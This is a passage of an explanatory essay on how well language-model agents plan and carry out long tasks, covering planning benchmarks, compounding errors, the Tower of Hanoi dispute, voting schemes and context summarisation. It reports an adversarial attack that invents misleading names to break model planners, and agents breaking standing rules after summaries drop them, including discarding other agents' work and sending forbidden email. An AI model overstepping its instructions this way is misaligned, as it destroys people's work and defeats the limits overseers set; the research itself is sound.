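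Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again:

| Tasks solved, out of 45 per domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
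| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (fetching tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
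| **All 360 tasks** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Language models can clearly plan now, but whether they plan better than classical planners is a closer question. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini did worse in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and in Rovers, where several vehicles share the work.

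GPT-5's longest valid plan, for an elevator task, had 1,729 steps. This is impressively accurate but is weak evidence of planning depth, because the elevator can carry passengers one at a time without any thinking ahead. Each passenger takes at most four actions: go to their floor, let them in, go to their destination, and let them out. Even with 470 passengers, the most in any of these tasks, that is at most 1,880 actions. The plan was also longer than necessary, since LAMA, another planner, solved all 45 elevator tasks with plans of at most 1,438 steps.

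In its written reasoning, Gemini also tended to use simple methods. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This always works and avoids a difficult search, but it takes extra moves. The study accepted any valid plan, and the models' method does not guarantee a shortest one. Classical planners remain much better when the shortest plan is required.

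### What names contribute

With scrambled names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini also wrote much more before answering, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. So the models use the meanings of words, but Gemini at least can mostly plan without them.

One possible explanation is that Gemini recognised the domains despite the scrambling. Its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules alone, but never the other four domains. If recognition explained the result, Gemini should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost seven in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. With one attempt per task, some of this is chance (Gemini did better on Transport after the scrambling), and a model might use a domain's similarity to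 a familiar one without mentioning it.

Unlike a random string, a misleading name suggests the wrong meaning. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models' plans fail. It received a reward whenever the target model failed, and a larger one when its names were far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names reduced success by more than 70%, even on fairly easy tasks. The target models could often still identify the domain, but their reasoning got worse and they corrected themselves less.

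Even a milder change reduces the number of valid plans. When Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names in small Blocksworld problems, valid plans fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed steps and more steps that weren't possible at that point. Replacing the names would not have affected a planner that worked purely with formal symbols. Language models seem to plan with a mixture of formal rules and associations, and the associations help when the names are apt.

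### Computing cost and programs that plan

The classical planners in the study by Corrêa and colleagues ran on one processor core and solved many tasks within seconds. The language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A classical planner is therefore more efficient when a task has a good PDDL description and the planner can handle it, while language models have the advantage on tasks that nobody has formalised.

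A model can write one program to solve all the problems in a domain, so that finding a plan for a new problem takes no further calls to the model. Chen and colleagues asked models for Python programs that choose an action in any given state. If a program picks an impossible action, their system replaces it with a random possible one, so every plan that reaches the goal is valid. Within fixed limits on time and memory, these programs solved more competition problems than classical planners did, including some with hundreds of objects.

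*GenePlan* (2026) improves such programs through repeated rounds of variation and selection. Its programs' plans scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means as good as the best plan any method found. Fast Downward scored 0.93 with 30 minutes per problem. *GenePlan* used GPT-4o and its smaller version, both weak by current standards. Removing the meaningful names made their programs much worse, though Chen and colleagues found that meaningless symbols sometimes made no difference or even helped. It isn't clear why the results differ.

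Like the Hanoi rule, these programs support premise 1, but they depend on the domain having a general method that the model can find.

### Choosing the first action by its late consequences

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A pays 1 now and nothing later. Action B pays nothing now and 10 later.

```
             now     later     total
start -- A -- 1 ------ 0          1
      \
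       - B -- 0 ----- 10         10
```

An agent that takes whatever pays most immediately chooses A and ends up with 1. Such a rule is called greedy. An agent that looks one step further chooses B and gets 10. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language-model agents which reason step by step behave like the greedy agent. They write the greedy rule as

π(*s*) = argmaxₐ *û*(*s*, *a*)

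which means that in state *s* the agent takes the action *a* with the highest score *û*. The score measures how good the action seems at that moment and may ignore everything that follows. They prove three propositions:

- Whenever the score ranks one action above another, there is a world in which the greedy agent gets nothing and the best plan gets as much as you like. In the tree, the 10 could be 10 million, and the agent would still choose A.
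- Keeping several partial plans instead of one, a method called beam search, doesn't solve the problem. If the agent keeps the eight partial plans with the highest scores, nine actions like A are enough to push out B before its reward appears.
- Looking one step past the immediate result is enough to find the best plan in some worlds where every agent that relies on such scores gets nothing.

Longer lookahead has the same weakness further out. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show that an agent which looks *k* steps ahead in an episode of *H* steps can lose at least

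*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋

where *R* is the largest reward for a single step. With rewards of up to 10, an episode of 101 steps and a lookahead of 4 steps, the loss can be 200. Their worst case places each reward just beyond the point where the agent stops looking.

They then tested the idea with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The task was to answer questions by moving through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and from the director to a birthplace. Every network contained a path to the answer, so the agent could fail only by choosing badly. They looked for first-step "traps", moves that had a high immediate score but led away from the answer or made the path much longer.

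| | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead of two steps | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the strategies they compared did equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed, so the first choice was decisive. But the trap figures for the greedy agent are less informative than they look, because the researchers defined a trap partly by its high immediate score, which is what a greedy agent follows. The paths are also short, typically two to four moves in the hardest set, which is about as many steps as models of this size can trace in a single forward pass on a star graph.

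FLARE, the method in the last column, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges actions by simulating many possible futures. Before each move, it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, with at most eight candidate actions in each state. It decides which action to simulate next by maximising

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(log *N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1))

*Q* is the average result so far of simulations that went through the action, and the *N*s count how often the search has visited the state and tried the action. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so promising actions get most of the simulations but no candidate is neglected for long. A language model compares whole simulated paths and scores them, and each path's score counts toward every action along it, including the first. FLARE takes the action with the best average, observes the result, and starts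 again.

Lookahead helps an agent that would otherwise choose actions by their immediate scores. On the hardest question set, lookahead with FLARE raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 46.9% to 58.1% in one agent framework and from 65.8% to 73.9% in another. Across three question sets and both frameworks, Llama 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth.

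### Whether written reasoning is greedy

The broader claim that step-by-step reasoning can't amount to planning assumes that such reasoning is a greedy policy, which is doubtful. A model can write "A gives 1 and then nothing, B gives nothing and then 10, so I choose B" before it acts. Although it writes this text one token at a time, it chooses the action by its later consequences. It can also recover from a wrong turn in the text by writing that a line of play fails and trying another. Classical planners similarly follow the most promising state in the queue and return to an earlier one if it leads nowhere.

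The propositions don't rule this out, because they concern scores that leave out the future. If each action's score is the total it will eventually bring, A scores 1 and B scores 10, so the greedy rule chooses correctly. Planners' estimates of the distance to the goal are meant to approximate such a score. The proofs fix a score first and then construct a world in which it fails. The appendix does the same for lookahead of any fixed length. These results are good reasons not to trust any easily computed score in every possible world, but they don't show how good the judgments of actual models are.

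The experiments don't settle it either. The greedy agent that represents reasoning takes the action with the highest immediate score, without writing at length about what might follow. The paper's results from ALFWorld, the simulated household, offer a fairer comparison. An agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded in 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, which is less than one task below the FLARE agent's result when there are 200 tasks. Wang and colleagues themselves credit the trained agent with partial lookahead.

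The Sokoban results in the study by Corrêa and colleagues support the same conclusion. A push that moves a box closer to its target can make the level impossible, so a greedy player easily gets stuck. GPT-4.1 solved none of the Sokoban tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, or 14 when the names were scrambled. This is suggestive at best, because some levels have only one box. Gemini also solved seven fewer tasks than the best classical planner, which searches systematically. The most plausible reading is that written reasoning can contain lookahead and that training makes models better at it, but that they still do it less thoroughly than a search program.

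FLARE can also look up exactly where each move in the fact networks leads, which agents often can't do. An agent planning a product launch, for example, has to predict the results of its actions, and those predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks.

### How often to plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should plan. They had Llama 3.3 70B play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and explore graphs that were only partly visible to it. Some agents never wrote a plan, and others wrote one at fixed intervals. In Crafter, planning about every four steps worked best. Planning before every step used more computation and gave worse results.

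The researchers blame instability. An agent that rewrites its plan at every step may walk toward some trees, decide that it needs stone, turn around, and then decide on trees again. In the graphs, the agents that planned at every step went back over old ground the most. Paglieri and colleagues describe this cost with the formula

*C* = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans between 0 and 1, and *k* is a constant. They use it to explain the idea and didn't measure its terms. By this formula, frequent planning does no harm if the plans are perfect.

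This may be why FLARE does well even though it replans after every move. In ALFWorld, FLARE scored 77.8%, while tree search without this replanning scored 73.5%. PARL, the system that learned from demonstrations, also did better when it replanned after each action. FLARE simulates its options and compares them before it changes course, whereas Paglieri and colleagues' agents just wrote a new plan. How often an agent should plan therefore depends on how good its plans are, and models have improved a good deal since Llama 3.3.

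Agents can also learn when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues first trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model. One version learned from the actions and the written plans, and the other from the same actions without the plans. The version that saw the plans made more progress in the game, so the words helped it learn what to do. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding progress in the game. The planning agent learned faster and came to plan only at some steps, but both versions eventually levelled off at about the same point and were still poor at finding food and shelter.

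The trained agent could carry out better plans than it could write. When the researchers then wrote plans for it themselves, it mined a diamond, the hardest achievement in Crafter, which no agent had managed alone in 100 attempts.

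## Carrying out a long plan without error

The Crafter agent acted better than it planned, whereas PARL often failed to carry out sound outlines. Premise 5 is that an agent can both carry out a long plan reliably and remember it. These are separate problems, because even an agent that forgets nothing will ruin a long plan if it makes enough small mistakes.

### How small errors add up

Step accuracy is the probability *p* that an agent carries out a single step correctly. If *p* is the same for every step and no step affects another, two steps in a row succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps succeed with probability *p*ᵗ. To find the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*, set *p*ᵗ = *s* and take logarithms, which gives

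*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At a step accuracy of 99%, the chance of finishing without an error falls to 50% after about 69 steps (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). At 99.9%, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short questions hide this. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a test score, but it lets an agent finish tasks ten times as long. Very long plans still require very low error rates. An agent that takes ten actions a day for ten years takes about 36,500 actions, and to have an even chance of getting them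 all right, its error rate can be no higher than about one in 53,000.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and errors are never corrected. None of these assumptions holds for language models, and the departures sometimes improve their performance.

### Errors that an agent can repair

LeCun used the same calculation in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of *n* tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Lawsen calculates that an answer of 10,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of being perfect with 99.99% accuracy per token, and a chance below 0.005% with 99.9% accuracy.

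A model can write a wrong line, notice that it contradicts an earlier one, and correct it. The weak point of the compounding-error argument is its assumption that one bad token spoils the answer for good. If an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 20% chance per step of noticing and getting back once it is off track, then in the long run it is on track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the time. This is true after a thousand steps or a million. Without repair, the chance of still being on track after a thousand steps is about 1 in 23,000. The port of Bun depended on this kind of repair, as agents worked through the compiler's list of errors.

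Some errors can't be repaired, such as an email sent to the wrong person or a deleted file with no backup. If one error in a hundred is of this kind and the agent catches all the others, the 69 steps become about 6,900, but the chance of success still declines exponentially with the length of the plan. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows more generally that a constant error rate cannot support plans of arbitrary length. To keep the same odds on a plan ten times as long, the agent has to cut its rate of unrepaired errors to a tenth. The same analysis shows that a longer plan can have a better guarantee than a shorter one if its steps are easier, so splitting a hard step into several simple ones may be worthwhile.

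Repair also requires the agent to look for its mistakes. Lookahead helps with this, and Wang and colleagues' agents with lookahead could recover no matter where their first error occurred.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately from planning by giving models a task that left them nothing to decide. Each model received in advance a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model was given a word as its plan, and it had to look up the number, add it to a running total, and report the total. If "apple" stands for 17 and "chair" for −40, the correct replies to "apple", "chair", "apple" are 17, −23 and −6.

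All but the smallest models answered the first turn almost perfectly. But when they had to reply without written reasoning, the chance that even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn, so step accuracy was falling as the task went on.

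Models may become less accurate over a long task because their context fills up, whatever it contains, or because they are influenced by their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by rewriting the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models still did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes most likely continues with more of them.

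Self-conditioning violates the assumption that errors are independent, because each error makes the next one more likely. It may also be common outside the laboratory. The researchers reviewed failed runs from three agent tests, which others had annotated, and judged that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in a shopping task and 20% in a test of general assistants resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the judgments were based on short descriptions of what went wrong.

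Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before each reply did not have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Prompting models without this training to reason step by step did not prevent the problem.

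Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context window sooner. The Qwen reasoning models made arithmetic errors in the checks, much as GPT-4 had replaced correct graph colourings with wrong ones. Showing a model only the last few turns worked better. Dropping the earlier turns is easy in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them.

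Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could handle in one turn while giving the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model they tested handled more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 handled 384, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in roughly 9,750 steps, close to the last row of the table. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these 2025 figures do not establish a limit.

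Sums are an easy test in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, or in groups. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. No model could multiply even two matrices correctly often enough without written reasoning, but with it the models again handled much longer chains.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about execution began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that reason in writing on four kinds of puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. At seven or eight disks, the models' success rate began to collapse, and with a few more disks it fell to zero. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to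 write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely changed the size at which they collapsed. The researchers concluded that such models have a fundamental limit in reasoning.

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse sharply as disks are added, even if its accuracy per move stays constant. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53%, eight disks 28%, nine disks 8%, and ten disks less than 1%.

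Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens or expected to. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks or slightly more, and the original tests went beyond that. The Apple researchers removed the cases with more than 12 disks from their revised version. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the researchers also showed that the first wrong move in the eight-disk attempts typically came around move 40. Stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move so near the start.

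Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Success still fell steeply at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks on and often moved back and forth endlessly, though every move was legal.

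The critics were clearly right about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's "agent" unless their own agent is there. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the first version of the Apple study counted models as failing on such cases. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat.

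Planning depth can explain this pattern. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but no planning after the first few. With three seats, there is little spare room, so the traveller has to look ahead. The Apple researchers replied that models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, where the solution takes 11 moves. That does look like a planning failure, since 11 moves are too few for small errors to add up.

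For the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the evidence suggests that the models knew the method. Lawsen asked several of the same models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple researchers answered that such programs are probably in the training data and that writing one doesn't show that a model can follow the steps. This is fair, but it implies that the models had the method. Supplying the method also didn't help, and it should have if the models lacked only a plan. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models knew what to do but failed to keep doing it.

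Constant step accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. The Apple researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most probable token, which removes random slips, and it collapsed slightly earlier than it had with random sampling. The model's most probable move was evidently wrong at some positions.

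### A million moves without an error

Five months after the Apple study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks, and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
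2. The system asks for the same move several times and counts identical replies as votes. It accepts a reply once that reply is three votes ahead of every other.
3. It throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.

Because no call sees the history, the model can't be influenced by its earlier mistakes, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This restores the assumption of constant step accuracy. Voting then corrects most of the errors that remain. If a single reply is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

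1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong, which is about the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short replies. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. With a lead of two votes, the error rate per move drops to about one in a million, and the chance of finishing is about 35%. With a lead of three, the error rate drops to one in a billion, and the chance of finishing is 99.9%. Each further vote cuts the error rate by another factor of 1,000, so a lead of four is enough for a task of a billion moves. An agent can therefore meet the condition that errors become rarer as the plan gets longer, with little extra computation.

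Voting assumes that errors are independent, and it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Discarding suspicious replies helps prevent this. Very long or badly formatted replies were a sign that the model was confused, and replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Such replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A few moves were still hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

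The system needs at least three calls per move, so the run took more than 3.1 million calls. The cost grows in proportion to *t* ln *t* for a task of *t* steps. Covering more moves per call is a poor way to save money, because two replies then agree only if they match on every move. By the researchers' formulas, at an error rate of one in 1,000, covering 10,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as covering one. The small model's replies were about as accurate as those of some more advanced models, and using it saved thousands of dollars.

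The obvious objection is that the system didn't have to plan, since Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt and decided in advance what counts as a step. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that steps in real work have irregular boundaries that someone has to discover, and that repeated sampling is a brute-force way to become reliable. The puzzle is also unusually convenient because a single line describes the whole position and every move has exactly one right answer. Two right answers therefore look identical, whereas two good replies to a customer's complaint will almost never match word for word.

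Meyerson and colleagues accept most of this. They say they set out to test execution, not insight, and they describe a first attempt at a version in which models also vote on how to divide a task, which gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. A program of a few lines would have solved the puzzle with far less computation, but the result is valuable because it shows that a language model's errors don't have to accumulate over a million steps, provided that someone can supply the steps and recognise when two answers agree.

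### Steps on which voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. The puzzle starts with *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row, with one gap between the colours. The two colours have to swap sides, and a piece can move only by sliding into the gap or jumping into it over a piece of the other colour. With 13 pieces of each colour, this takes 195 moves, far fewer than the million in MAKER's task. The prompt again included the winning strategy.

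Errors on the Tower of Hanoi were spread thinly over all the moves. On Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but the model was wrong more than half the time at a few positions. At those positions *p* is below 0.5, so under the voting formula, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Average accuracy over all steps doesn't show whether errors are concentrated on particular steps. Suppose a model always gets the same 194 of the 195 moves right and the remaining one wrong. Its average step accuracy is 99.5%, from which the formula *p*ᵗ predicts that it will finish 37% of the time, but it will never finish.

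The LEAD method adds lookahead. The model first gives several independent answers for the next move, and the system accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model repeatedly writes out eight moves in a row, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. Each eight-move run counts as one vote on the disputed move, and voting continues until one option is three votes ahead. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it.

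| Model and pieces per colour | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces and never with 15, although the smaller puzzle takes fewer moves. A single hard position is enough to cause this. The hard positions differed a good deal between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that letting different models vote together might help, but they did not test this. LEAD can also miss an error, because it never looks ahead if the first answers all agree on the same wrong move.

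Splitting a task into isolated calls limits self-conditioning by keeping the model's past errors out of its context, but it also removes the context in which the model could notice an error. Once MAKER accepts a wrong move, every later call starts from the resulting position as if it were correct. The best amount of context is probably somewhere between isolated calls and the full history, and it depends on whether the model is more likely to repeat its mistakes or to catch them.

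### Counting until the count is lost

Counting means repeatedly adding one, and few rules are simpler. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, a Stanford study, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 126 versions of language models a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained, without letting them use tools. The lists started at about 32 items and got longer as long as the average error stayed below 5% of the length.

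Every model could count only up to a limit, which was far below the amount of text it can take in. Up to that limit, it usually gave the exact number. Beyond it, the answers jumped abruptly to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. Newer models often counted further than older ones, but versions that reason in writing did little better than the ordinary versions and sometimes did worse, despite using several times as many tokens.

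Dai and Fan examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model that made its first error at 27 items. Along one direction, the activations varied linearly with the true count up to that point, and then the relationship disappeared. When the researchers replaced some of these activations with ones from lists of other lengths, the model's answer changed, so it was using them to count. They compare this to counting on fingers, because the model has a limited number of internal states and starts guessing when they run out.

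GPT-5.4 mini also made more counting errors when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem while counting than when the researchers added an equally long piece of irrelevant code. Keeping a second count interfered less than solving a problem did.

Dai and Fan's experiment mainly tests what a model's activations can keep track of, because the model reads the whole list at once and then has to report a number that it never wrote down. In this respect it is much like the star graphs that models had to solve in one pass. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that language models lack a general ability to follow rules. Written reasoning could in principle remove the limit, if the model numbered the items one by one. The reasoning models evidently didn't do this reliably, which counts against premise 3 as a description of what models do, though not of what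 they could do. For an agent with a long plan, the most troubling feature of the failure is that a confident but wrong "500" looks the same as a correct answer, so nothing prompts the agent to check.

By contrast, a model that writes the count at every step can keep it accurate for hundreds of steps. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records, one per message, without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to give the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, and add two numbers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong, but its errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, a difference that a single figure for step accuracy would have hidden. Errors rose partly because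 only the second half contained repeats from more than 100 steps back.

The model had counted perfectly, but it lost count in all 20 runs when Serval put irrelevant text before each message. The same happened when the added text was a list of the codes seen so far, which was meant to help. In another experiment, he raised one of the model's own counts by 10. The model still added one correctly each time, so its step accuracy was perfect, but it carried the extra 10 through all 20 runs and every answer was wrong.

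A program that knew the true count reminded the model of it before each message, which corrected the model within two steps in every run. An agent working alone would need a record of its own progress that was more reliable than its latest answer.

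## Keeping a plan beyond the context window

Serval's program recorded a single number. An agent with a long plan needs an outside record of everything it must not lose, including the plan itself.

Most agents add every thought, action and result to the context. As *MEMENTO* (2026) explains, this history grows with the task while the window stays the same size, so a long enough task will fill it. The agents that ported Bun took in enough fresh text to fill a million-token window 5,900 times. A larger window only postpones the problem, and models tend to use information less well when the input is long. The second half of premise 5 therefore depends on whether an agent can continue its task after losing the text in which it made its plan.

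### Files, summaries, retrieval and handovers

The simplest solution is to write the plan to a file. A to-do list on disk takes up no room in the context window until the agent opens it, and it stays the same when the agent moves to a new window. But the agent or its harness has to open the file at the right moment and keep it accurate. If the agent ticks off a job it hasn't finished, every later window starts from that mistake.

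A harness can also shorten the history automatically. When the history reaches a set length, a model writes a summary that replaces the older messages. *MEMENTO* uses "compaction" for starting a new window with only the agent's saved notes, and "context folding" for doing so while also keeping everything since the latest note. An agent that last took notes ten actions ago would lose the record of those actions under compaction but keep it under folding.

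With retrieval, the agent stores notes outside the context window and looks up the ones it needs. Generative Agents, a 2023 system that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey of long tasks, ranked its stored memories by how recent, important and relevant they were. A store can grow almost without limit, but the right note becomes harder to find, and old notes may contradict new ones. If one note gives a wedding date as 12 June and a later note moves it to the 19th, an agent that retrieves only the older note will book the wrong day. One benchmark in the survey required agents to find the relevant facts among competing and outdated ones, and seven systems averaged 27.9%.

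An agent can also hand part of the task to another agent, which works in its own context window and returns only the result. In the port, this kept each copy's context free of the other copies' compiler errors. The first agent has to pass along whatever the second needs, because the second can't see the original conversation.

Some harnesses use a separate context manager to select or compress material for the acting model. In others, according to *CarryOn* (2026), the acting model manages its own memory, and developers may train it to do so.

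### One cycle in the port of Bun

Suppose that one of the agents in the port has to get one of the roughly 100 units of the program to compile, and that its harness uses automatic summaries. (The details of this example are invented.)

1. The harness opens a window with the translation guide and one entry from the to-do list.
2. The agent opens the saved compiler errors for its unit and finds 48 of them.
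3. It fixes them one at a time and runs the compiler after each edit. Every edit and every result makes the history longer.
4. After 31 fixes, the history reaches its limit, and the harness has a model summarise it.
5. The harness opens a new window with the guide, the to-do entry and the summary, and the agent goes on to error 32.

The summary might read:

> I am working on the style sheet parser. I have fixed 31 of the 48 errors. The other 17 concern how long memory stays in use. The next step is to run the compiler.

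All of this is correct, and the agent can continue from it. But suppose Sumner had told the agent early in the session never to set aside unsaved changes, because other agents were working in the same folder. The ban has nothing to do with the remaining 17 errors, so the summary leaves it out. Later, the agent wants to know whether an error predates its edits. The quickest way to check is to set aside the unsaved changes briefly, which also removes the other agents' work. Commands of this kind did cause damage in the first minutes of the port.

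The agent can lose a negative result in the same way. If it moved a function to another unit and found that this created a circular dependency between the two units, a summary that lists only completed work would let it try the same move again. The translation guide avoids both problems because it is a file that the harness loads unchanged into every window.

### How often a summary drops a rule

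In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after their context is summarized. Each test session began with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that conflicted with the rule. Chen ran seven models from different developers through nine sessions, three times each. A program checked each model's final action, for example by looking at the recipient's address.

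No model broke a rule when the whole history was in context, but after the history was summarized once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0% for GLM-5.1. In sessions that had never contained a rule, the models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time.

Omitting the rule from the summary probably caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back. It also followed the rule throughout a longer, unsummarised history, so the length of the text didn't cause the violations.

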